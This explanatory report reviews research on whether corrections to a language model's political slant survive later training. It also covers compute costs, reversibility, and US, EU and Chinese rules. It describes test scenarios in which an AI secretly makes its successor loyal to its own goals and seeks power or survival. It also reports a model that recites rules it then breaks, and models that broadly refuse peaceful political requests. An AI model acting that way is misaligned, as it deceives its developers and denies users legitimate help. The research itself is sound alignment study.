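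The other prediction is that a model with more corrective training reverts faster. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The models with the most positive training wrote the most positive text at first, but their positivity fell fastest and they ended up more negative than the others. Experiments with safe and unsafe answers showed a similar pattern. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining, which is worrying because commercial models are far larger than those tested.

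But the later training in the film-review experiment pushed in exactly the opposite direction to the earlier training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that someone can easily reverse a correction on purpose, but much weaker evidence that a correction fades when the model is trained on something unrelated, such as how to handle refunds.

### Adding documents to pretraining

If models do return to what they learned in pretraining, a developer could put the correction there. The usual method is to add synthetic documents, which are texts one model writes to train another. The developer describes the desired behaviour and has a model write thousands of articles, reports and textbook chapters that mention or illustrate it. These are mixed with ordinary text, and the new model learns from them by next-word prediction before any post-training. The developer hopes the model will learn what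 kind of assistant it is and behave accordingly in situations that no training example covers.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough public test of this idea. They asked whether AI models behave badly partly because their corpora contain so much text about AI behaving badly, from science fiction to safety research. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, and changed only the text about AI. One version had the ordinary corpus. For another, they filtered out most text about AI by keyword, which removed about 9 per cent of the corpus. Two more versions had the ordinary corpus plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, which showed well-behaved AI systems in one version and badly behaved ones in the other.

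The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. The misaligned one typically serves the AI's power or survival at people's expense. In one question, the model has to design its successor, and the misaligned action is to secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals instead of the developers'.

All the models then went through the same post-training on Olmo 3's example conversations and preference pairs. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column shows the results when a system prompt describes the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

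| Text about AI in the corpus | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Most AI text filtered out | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Good examples added in midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Good examples added at the very end | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
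| Bad examples added in midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Bad examples added at the very end | 74% | 46% | 43% |

The good examples made a very large difference, and most of it remained after post-training. These figures make the method look a little better than it is, because they come from 2,671 questions for which the researchers had generated thousands of documents about similar situations. But the good examples worked just as well on the other 1,503 questions, for which the researchers had generated no such documents. On those questions, misaligned choices fell from 40 to 6 per cent before post-training.

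A developer could use this method without restarting pretraining. Adding the documents only in midtraining gave about four-fifths of the full benefit with the assistant prompt, but only half without a system prompt. Adding 500 million tokens of documents at the very end, a tenth of the full version's amount, did nearly as well as adding them throughout.

Filtering was much less effective than adding good examples. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model had hardly ever read about an AI in a high-stakes situation, whereas many of the good examples show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it. By analogy, a developer might reduce political slant more by adding examples of fair treatment than by deleting slanted articles. The examples probably need to be specific, because stories with a generally admirable AI character were much less effective than documents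 about the kinds of situation in the test.

Bad examples spread throughout pretraining at first made the model worse than the ordinary one, as expected. After both models had the same post-training, it was better than the ordinary one, at 21 per cent against 34. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned clearly what bad behaviour is may be easier to train out of it, which would fit earlier research on toxic text. But bad examples added late left the model worse than the ordinary one even after post-training. The researchers also trained each version only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance. At the least, a developer who adds documents can't judge the final effect from the base model.

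Tice and colleagues also tested the prediction that later training brings the old behaviour back. They trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the rates of misaligned choices stayed roughly where post-training had left them. This extra training is much closer to what happens to a commercial model than Ji's film reviews are, and the result is good evidence against a general drift back to the behaviour learned in pretraining.

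It does not show that the documents' effect would survive every kind of training. Olmo 3's safety examples mostly concern misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and have little to do with an AI seeking power, so post-training did little to counteract the documents. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, all of them started giving harmful answers on other subjects too, and the good examples did not prevent this. Post-training also removed most of the documents' effect on personality traits such as narcissism.

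Models trained without such documents can also have a low rate. Versions of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 similar in size to Tice's models made misaligned choices on 8 and 13 per cent of the questions with the assistant prompt, although they differ from those models in many other ways.

### Documents compared with questions and answers

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found much less durable effects. They chose compassion for animals because post-training data seldom mentions it, which makes the effect of new data easier to see. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 synthetic documents, such as policy memos and research abstracts, that present concern for animal welfare as part of competent work. They trained another copy on about as many questions with compassionate answers. They then tested both copies on 26 questions, such as how a city should move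 a colony of foxes out of a park, and a language model graded the answers.

Then they trained both copies further on ordinary questions and answers that had nothing to do with animals.

| Unrelated examples so far | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

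The last difference is not statistically significant. Most of the documents' advantage disappeared during the first 2,500 examples, which is very little training by commercial standards.

The two copies also learned from unequal amounts of text. The documents contained 5.12 million tokens and the answers only 0.19 million, about a twenty-seventh as many, because the documents were longer and the researchers trained the other copy on the answers alone, without the questions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that they therefore can't separate the effect of format from the effect of quantity. The initial gap of 36 points might have been much smaller if the copy trained on answers had received 27 times as much text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which marked the test, had also written the documents, so its marking may have been biased towards their style.

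Unrelated training raised the score of the copy that had learned from answers by 11 points, perhaps because the model got better at answering questions in general. A rise like this could hide some loss of compassion in both copies, which is another reason the scores in the last row are hard to interpret.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh summarise these results inconsistently. In the abstract, they write that the advantage disappears after 5,000 examples. But in their list of contributions they say that gains survive conventional fine-tuning, and in the conclusion they call training on documents more robust than training on answers. The abstract fits the table better, since the copy trained on documents lost 29 points while the other copy lost none.

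The content of the documents still affected the model's answers after further training, even though documents no longer had an advantage over questions and answers. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained one model on documents about animals and another on similar documents about urban density. After further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the first model scored 55.7 per cent and the second 44.8 per cent.

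The effects of Tice and colleagues' documents lasted much better. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training matters, because they added documents to a finished assistant while Tice and colleagues added them to a base model. That can't be the whole explanation, because when Brazilek and Tidmarsh used the base version of Llama, it also lost much of its compassion in ordinary fine-tuning. Quantity seems at least as likely a reason. Tice's models were trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, roughly a thousand times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used. That training also adjusted all of the models' parameters, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh used LoRA.

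### When later training pushes the other way

Training on more documents is not enough if the post-training data contradicts them. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, with models of up to 110 billion parameters and up to a billion tokens of midtraining. They invented a world in which the model decides which ship to send on a trading run and can either follow a charter of fairness rules or choose the cheapest crew.

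The researchers trained the largest model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice, so the examples didn't show which one mattered. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that put profit before the charter, the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time.

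The same effect appeared in the other direction, but it was weaker. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 92 per cent of the time after fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, and 46 per cent of the time when 2 per cent of the examples favoured the charter. In all three models that Baines and colleagues compared, changing the mix of fine-tuning examples had more effect than large changes in the number of documents.

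This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the larger dataset prevails. One possible explanation is that the model may have kept its fit to the documents, which is what Ji's theorem concerns, but stopped acting on them. It could still recite the charter, and in conversation it expressed a preference for rules over profit about as often as before. A chatbot could likewise explain its commitment to political balance very well while writing slanted summaries, and a tester who only asked about its principles would miss the problem.

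Models also learned rules poorly from the documents when the fine-tuning examples didn't demonstrate them. In another experiment, the examples covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on documents about the charter raised the largest model's compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent, but a 27-billion-parameter model's compliance rose only from 26 to 37 per cent. The gains shrank further when the researchers replaced documents that showed those two clauses being applied with general descriptions of the clauses. A developer who wants balanced answers on abortion should therefore train the model on examples of such answers rather than rely on a general principle of fairness.

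The type of later training also matters, but the evidence conflicts on which type better preserves the effect of earlier training. In one of Baines's experiments, documents about the charter raised compliance by 34 points when supervised fine-tuning followed and by 8 points when reinforcement learning followed. A version of the model that wrote out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter but then chose profit. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found the reverse: supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion for animals, and reinforcement learning did not. A developer therefore has to test whether a correction survives the kind of training the model will get.

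The trading game is artificial, and the conflicting examples covered the exact task being tested. Baines and colleagues also warn that leading companies may use better methods than theirs. Still, the models tested were much larger than Tice's, and the result is a serious concern for correcting political slant, because conflicting examples are common in politics.

### Why politics may be harder

Tice's documents illustrate the principle that an AI shouldn't deceive its developers to gain power, which hardly anyone disputes. There is no such agreement about how many migrants a country should admit, so documents in which an AI recommends a number would only create a new slant. The developer could instead write documents about an AI that helps a Republican and a Democrat equally well, which people on both sides could accept.

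The model that writes the documents can also affect the result. Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave the same template to three models and trained a copy of Llama on each set of documents. The copy trained on Gemini's documents scored 46.7 per cent, compared with 38.4 per cent for Claude's and 37.3 per cent for Grok's. Since the choice of writing model made this much difference for animal welfare, it could well matter for gun control too.

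The larger problem is that ordinary post-training data contains many political examples. Tice's models kept their good behaviour through fine-tuning on Olmo 3's examples, but few of those concern AI systems seeking power. Ceron and colleagues found that the same collection has far more left-leaning examples than right-leaning ones. Left-leaning examples make up about 2 per cent of the collection, roughly the share of opposing examples in the trading game. The comparison is loose, because the political examples cover many subjects and the 164 trading examples all covered one task. But a developer who adds balanced documents in midtraining and then fine-tunes on unbalanced data could lose much of the benefit. The slant that Waight and colleagues produced with Chinese state media survived post-training, but that post-training was in English and probably contained little about Chinese politics.

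Removing text from the corpus won't protect a correction from later training either. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that knowledge filtered out before pretraining is hard to restore with later fine-tuning, but a stance is different from a missing fact. A model that has never read a technical procedure has to learn every step of it, whereas any useful model already knows the arguments for and against gun control, so later training only needs to change which ones it favours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity.

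### Political answers after further training

No one appears to have published a study of whether a correction to a model's political slant lasts through further ordinary training. Political Consistency Training, which Phan and colleagues used to make a small model more even-handed, would be an obvious method to test.

The closest evidence comes from Bhatia and colleagues' tests of standard preference training. All three training methods lowered the probability of a neutral answer on abortion, immigration and climate change. The drops ranged from 0.05 to 0.24 across the three topics, and from 0.10 to 0.17 on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues regard changes of this size as small, and some of the drop may only reflect fewer refusals. But a developer who had just trained a model to be neutral would want to know that the next routine stage of training made it less neutral.

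Training on other subjects can also change a model's political answers. Training on film reviews did so in the experiment by Kamal and colleagues, even though their method made only small adjustments to the model. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers trained models to support sports teams from either the American South or the coasts. The models' political answers changed, but in no clear pattern.

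The researchers suggest that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, since they denied having any before the training. If so, later training could undo a correction that depends on the model declining to take sides. For example, a company that trains a chatbot to talk about its favourite football team could accidentally teach it to state a political preference.

### New topics and other languages

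A correction may also have to work on topics and in languages that the developer left out of the training data. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), researchers trained pairs of models, one on feedback reflecting Democrats' preferences and one on feedback reflecting Republicans'. They left out one issue area at a time and tested both models on it, with five training runs for each combination. The two versions of Qwen gave different answers even in the areas left out of their training. The two versions of Mistral and of GPT-OSS also differed in some of those areas.

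Political training can therefore spread from one issue to another, which is encouraging for a developer who can't cover every issue. However, the main measure counted any difference between the paired models, regardless of its political direction. In GPT-OSS, that direction varied with the issue and the wording of the prompt. A correction that reduces a left lean on migration could conceivably change the answers on gun control without making them more balanced.

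The best evidence on languages comes from *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* by Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025). They tested 15 models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, using the same European voting-advice statements as Ceron and colleagues, and kept the six whose answers were reasonably consistent across wordings. These six gave much the same political answers in every language, apart from a few differences on issues such as environmental protection. The training data in each language could happen to lean the same way, so this agreement alone doesn't prove that a model draws on one set of opinions in all five languages.

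Weeber and colleagues used DPO to train Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B on statements from party manifestos, using only English text. They trained one version of each model to agree with left-wing statements and disagree with right-wing ones, and another to do the reverse, with 20,000 examples per version. The answers moved left or right by almost the same amount in all five languages. The only significant exception they describe was the version of Llama trained to the right, whose answers on the welfare state differed between languages.

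Training the models to the right had a much stronger effect than training them to the left, since they already leaned left. But the effect looked smaller when the models wrote freely. When they were asked for opinionated summaries on four issues, the models trained to the right leaned left less than the originals did, though almost all of the models still leaned left. A developer who tested only whether a model agrees with statements would overestimate how much its ordinary writing had changed.

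These results probably don't apply to every language. The five languages in the experiment are all Western and have plenty of training text. Waight and colleagues and Nadeem and colleagues studied other languages and found that a model's answers can vary with the language. A correction made in English may therefore have less effect when the slant came from text in another language. Weeber and colleagues also tested only two small models, trained them only in English, and did not train them further.

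A correction can spread to languages where it isn't wanted. A developer who moves a model to the midpoint between Democrats and Republicans may also shift its answers to German users, for whom that midpoint has no special significance. Adding a little German training data might not prevent this, because training in one language can affect the others. Equal treatment of opposing requests is a more suitable goal across countries than a midpoint between two parties.

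### A durability test

A developer could measure how well a correction lasts by training the corrected model further and testing it again. The test needs at least four copies of the same starting model. One stays uncorrected, one learns from balanced documents, one learns from balanced answers, and one gets neutral text as a control. The documents and the answers should contain the same number of tokens that count towards the training loss, so that the comparison doesn't repeat the problem in the animal experiment. Each copy needs several runs.

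All the copies then go through the same further training. More than one kind of training is needed, because a correction can survive one kind and fail in another.

| Further training | What it imitates |
|---|---|
| Customer-service and coding conversations with no politics | Ordinary product work |
| General preference training or reinforcement learning | The developer's next release |
| The customer-service data with 2% left-leaning political answers | A slanted dataset that nobody checked |
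| The customer-service data with 2% right-leaning political answers | The same mistake in the other direction |
| Opinionated answers about sport, food and films | A livelier personality |

The developer should test the copies before this training and several times during it, for example after 500, 2,500, 5,000 and 50,000 examples, and continue until the scores settle. In the animal experiment, a test after 2,500 examples would have shown a significant advantage for documents, but that advantage had disappeared by 5,000 examples.

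At each point, the developer should repeat every test it ran before the correction, including those on held-out topics. The tests should also cover languages that were not used in the correction, including at least one with little text in the corpus. Native speakers should check the translations and add questions about issues that matter in their own countries, since a question about Medicare, even perfectly translated into Hindi, does little to test for slant on Indian politics.

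The uncorrected copy is essential because further training can move it too. If *U* is the slant of the uncorrected copy and *C* the slant of the corrected one, the share of the correction that remains at time *t* is

retention = (*U*ₜ − *C*ₜ) / (*U*₀ − *C*₀)

Suppose the uncorrected copy starts at +0.60 on a scale of support for more migration and the corrected copy at +0.10, a difference of 0.50. After both are trained on 5,000 customer-service examples, they score +0.45 and +0.35. The difference is now 0.10, so retention is 20 per cent. Comparing the corrected copy with the old score of +0.60 would put retention at 50 per cent, because it would wrongly credit the correction with the 0.15 drop that customer-service training caused in the uncorrected copy.

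By the same formula, about 80 per cent of the effect of Tice's documents remained after post-training when the system prompt described the model only as an AI assistant.

Retention can mislead if further training removes the slant from both copies. If the uncorrected copy ends at +0.10 and the corrected copy at +0.05, retention is 10 per cent, but the corrected copy is closer to neutral than ever before. The developer should publish the scores along with the percentage, and give them separately for each topic and language, because an average could hide that a correction lasts in English but vanishes in Hindi. Retention is also meaningless if the correction had no clear initial effect.

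A company that plans to fine-tune another developer's model can first run a small trial with its own data, testing the model for slant before and after the training. A buyer who can't train the model should ask the developer for the full test results and repeat a fixed set of political tests on each new version.

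## Cost, reversibility and public accountability

The stage at which a developer corrects a model's slant affects how often they can test and repeat the correction. A new system prompt needs no training, a small fine-tune can take less than an hour of computing, and a new corpus requires retraining the whole model. The stage also affects how quickly the developer can undo a mistake and how easily an owner or a government can misuse the method.

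### What the training costs

By a common rule of thumb, training takes 6*ND* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust that parameter.

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. By the rule, one run takes 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (550 × 10⁹), or about 2.3 × 10²² operations. They report about 20,000 hours on the H100, Nvidia's AI processor. The two figures imply that each chip ran at roughly a third of its advertised maximum speed, which is normal for large training runs. The table uses the same speed for smaller jobs on the same model.

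| What the developer runs | Tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of pretraining and midtraining | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 20,000 |
| Midtraining only | 50 billion | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 1,800 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, as in the experiment | 4 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 145 |
| Reinforcement learning on 1,000 prompts | 8 million | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.3 |

The last row assumes eight answers of 1,000 tokens to each prompt and a single pass through them. It leaves out writing and judging the answers, but even ten times as much work would take only three hours. If renting an H100 costs $2.50 an hour, the whole run costs $50,000, midtraining about $4,500 and the smallest job less than a dollar.

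Preparing the data can take more computation than training on it. Running a model without training it takes about two operations per parameter per token. The two classifiers that Ceron and colleagues used have 58 billion parameters together, so labelling all 550 billion tokens would take 6.4 × 10²² operations, nearly three times as many as training the 6.9-billion-parameter model. A sample is enough to measure a corpus's slant, but a developer who wants to remove or repeat documents has to label the whole corpus.

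Synthetic documents have a similar problem. Tice and colleagues used other models to generate nearly 15 million of them, totaling about 11 billion tokens. Generating a token with the largest open model they used, which has 32 billion parameters, takes about 64 billion operations, while training the smaller model on it takes only 41 billion. Adding the documents also lowered the trained models' average score on seven common tests of ability by up to 4 percentage points.

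A system prompt requires no training, but the model has to process it in every conversation. For this model, a 500-token prompt takes about 7 × 10¹² operations each time, so processing it in 300 million conversations would take as much computing as repeating midtraining. The actual amount is much lower because developers can store the calculations for a fixed prompt and reuse them.

### Scaling up to a frontier model

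Leading companies rarely publish the size of their models, so this example is hypothetical. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 42 million H100 hours. That is 35 days on 50,000 chips and about $105 million at the same rental price. Repeating the last eleventh of the training would take about three days and cost nearly $10 million. The reinforcement learning on 1,000 prompts would take about eight chip-hours and cost about $20.

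The full run costs about 2,100 times as much as it did for the small model, because the model has more parameters and trains on more tokens. The fine-tune costs only 29 times as much, because it uses the same number of tokens. Fine-tuning therefore becomes cheaper relative to the full run as models grow. So does labelling the corpus, which falls to about a tenth of the full run's cost.

Changing the corpus adds less cost than these figures suggest if the developer was going to train a new model anyway. The only extra expense is then preparing the data, though the model may also lose some ability. The developer still can't afford a second frontier run as a control, so it has to test the new corpus on small models first to judge whether it is likely to work.

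### How long an error takes to undo

Once someone notices a mistake in a system prompt, the developer can restore the old text within minutes. A bad fine-tune is almost as easy to undo if the developer kept the previous version of the model. If the fine-tune used LoRA, the developer only has to remove the added parameters. But going back also discards any other improvements in the new version, and training a better replacement takes days, including testing.

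An error in midtraining takes longer to correct because the developer also has to repeat all the post-training that followed. To correct an error in the original corpus, the developer has to retrain the model from the start. At the Olmo 3 team's pace, that would take about eight weeks even if the new corpus were ready. The developer can use a prompt or a fine-tune as a temporary correction.

Noticing an error in the training corpus may be the slowest part of reversing it. A bad prompt can change a chatbot's answers overnight, as Grok's users saw in July 2025. But a skewed corpus produces a new model, and no earlier version differs from it only in its politics, so people may mistake the slant for part of the model's general character.

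The developer may also not control every copy of the model. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a restriction in the software a provider uses to run a model affects only that provider's service, but a restriction in the weights is in every copy of them. A company that has released a model's weights can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it. This problem is worse if the correction was itself a mistake and was made hard to undo.

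### Who can see a correction, and who can misuse it

If a developer can undo a correction in minutes, an owner can introduce a slant just as quickly. The owner of a chatbot could change its prompt in the last week of an election campaign and restore it afterwards. Doing the same through the corpus would take months and involve far more employees, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist, so in this respect the high cost of retraining protects the public.

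Outsiders can check a prompt or a fine-tune much more easily than a training corpus. A prompt fits on a few pages, and one person can read a thousand training examples in a few days, but nobody can read a corpus of 550 billion tokens. Removing documents also removes the facts in them, so a change to the corpus affects what the model knows as well as which side it favours. A user who asks about a strike and gets an answer with little detail can't tell whether the developer deleted the reports or nobody wrote any.

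Publishing a prompt helps only if the model is using that prompt, and readers can't confirm this for themselves. Refusals are even harder to monitor. Liu and colleagues note that researchers can find and count the posts a social network deletes, whereas only the user who gets a refusal sees it. Refusals can also affect private work that social networks never moderated, such as drafting a letter or translating a leaflet.

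Ceron and colleagues think real political neutrality is impossible and care more about whether developers document the corpus. Documentation would allow outsiders to trace a model's behaviour to its source and audit it. They suggest policymakers could require developers to explain particular choices, such as filtering out certain pages. Jillian Fisher and others also argued in 2025 that complete neutrality is impossible, but concluded that developers should approximate it, for instance by presenting several reasonable views or being open about a model's lean.

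These positions are compatible, but they lead to different priorities. Documentation does little for a voter who has just read a one-sided summary of a ballot measure. Approximate neutrality can help that voter, and testers can measure how close a model comes to neutrality. But someone has to decide what counts as neutral, and without documentation the public can't see or dispute that decision.

Documentation is also less informative than Ceron and colleagues hope. Their correlations can't establish which data caused a slant, so an auditor would need experiments as well as a description of the data. But the auditor would need only a sample of the corpus. Ceron and colleagues used under half a million documents to measure the imbalance in Dolma 3's labels with very little sampling error. A company that won't publish its corpus could let auditors draw a random sample themselves, which would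 reveal far less about its trade secrets.

### The United States: rules for federal purchases

The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, covers only models that federal agencies buy. The first of its two principles, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan and forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find them.

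The order's use of the word "intentionally" could make the method of correction matter. A slant learned from an unexamined web corpus is arguably unintentional, while training a model towards a chosen midpoint is plainly deliberate. A developer who makes such a correction would be safer publishing it, since the order lets vendors comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

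The order names only one example of an ideological dogma, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Its general wording also covers a right-wing slant, but a vendor could easily conclude that the government is more worried about a left-wing one. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argues that the order will promote censorship and make AI less reliable.

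The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) sets out how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must request some documents for every purchase and may ask for more, depending on how they plan to use the model.

| Subject | Required in every purchase | At the agency's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and post-training | A model, system or data card, which often summarises the training | Steps that affect factual accuracy; training done abroad; changes made to satisfy foreign governments |
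| System prompt | Nothing specific | Instructions, especially for questions with incomplete, conflicting or disputed answers |
| Tests | Any scores on the card | Results and methods of bias tests, such as paired political prompts |
| Changes by a reseller | Nothing specific | Added prompts, filters and fine-tuning |

Every vendor must also supply an acceptable-use policy, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies should avoid asking for model weights where practicable. Since a model card is enough, a vendor could meet the minimum without naming any source of training data. The optional disclosures are much more useful for judging a correction, but vendors give them to the agency, not the public.

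Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance doesn't bind national security systems, although the budget office encourages its use there, and it expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on the new contract requirements. In a memo on 20 October, the Pentagon called compliance mandatory and supplied template contract language, which its branches can adapt to the risk of each purchase, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

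The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, had more trouble turning the principles into a contract clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes more than 75 comments on the GSA's June draft. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, objected to being responsible for models it doesn't control. A trade coalition said that contractors in this position generally can't guarantee a model's neutrality. This objection is strong because a reseller can change the prompt but usually can't inspect the corpus or the post-training.

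The final clause is much weaker. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA dropped the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model for accuracy and objectivity. The government may test the model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend its use at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. That rule at least covers later updates that undo a correction, but a contractor can comply only if somebody tests each new version.

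Critics welcomed the changes but still had concerns. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman calls the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could label content they dislike "ideological" and refuse to work with the vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology sees less room for political pressure than before, but still some. Publishing a set of test questions and a pass mark would limit it further, because vendors and the public could check whether officials treated both sides' models alike.

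The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and GSA scheduled it to join its main set of government-wide contracts on 6 November. GSA issued it as a temporary departure from its normal regulations, so formal rulemaking and another round of public comments are still to come, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause defines a "fully open" model as one whose training, validation and test data are public, along with its code and parameters. Publishing a corpus therefore brings a small advantage, because contractors needn't pass the clause's foreign-control rules on to suppliers of fully open models.

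### The European Union: a public summary of the training data

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of any general-purpose model on the EU market, including an open-source one, to publish a summary of the model's training data. The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce copyright, privacy and other rights, and the rule sets no standard of political neutrality.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training from pretraining to fine-tuning. Providers must name large public datasets and describe their other sources, including data from users. They must list the top 10 per cent of web domains by the amount of text supplied, though small companies can give a shorter list. They must also identify the models used to generate any synthetic data, which could show that a chatbot was trained on a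 rival's answers.

An outsider could count left- and right-leaning news sites from the list of domains. But providers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources, so the count wouldn't show how much each site contributed. The list would also miss text copied to other sites, which is where Waight and colleagues found most of the Chinese propaganda. And because the summary covers training data, a provider can leave out the system prompt and the pages that a search tool retrieves.

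The training-data summary is better suited to a correction made by fine-tuning. If another company modifies a model enough to become its legal provider, the company only has to describe the data it added and name the original model. Its summary would therefore separate the correction data from the data used to train the original model.

The EU duty to publish a summary of a model's training content began on 2 August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found five summaries, none from a major provider. The search took place before enforcement began, so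 it may be a poor guide to what companies do when they can be fined.

### China: limits on what a model may answer

Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 Chinese regulation, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, that requires providers to restrict content threatening state power, national unity or social stability. It also requires them to use lawful sources of training data and to improve the data's accuracy, objectivity and diversity. Providers have to reconcile these data requirements with the direct limits on answers.

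Liu and colleagues tested how such limits might appear in ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community, changing only the country in each request. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional place. Whether a request would help people organise affected their responses more than whether it supported or criticised the government, and they often refused to help with peaceful pro-government rallies.

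This matches earlier research on Chinese censorship of social media, which found that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but suppress attempts to organise. However, the Chinese models also refused some requests that involved only criticism. The experiment can't show that regulation caused the refusals, since the models also differ in their training data and their developers' choices. Liu and colleagues suggest that broad refusals are safer for providers, who risk punishment if they answer too much but very little if they refuse too much. Vague terms in an American contract could have the same effect if vendors fear losing the contract more than giving users empty answers.
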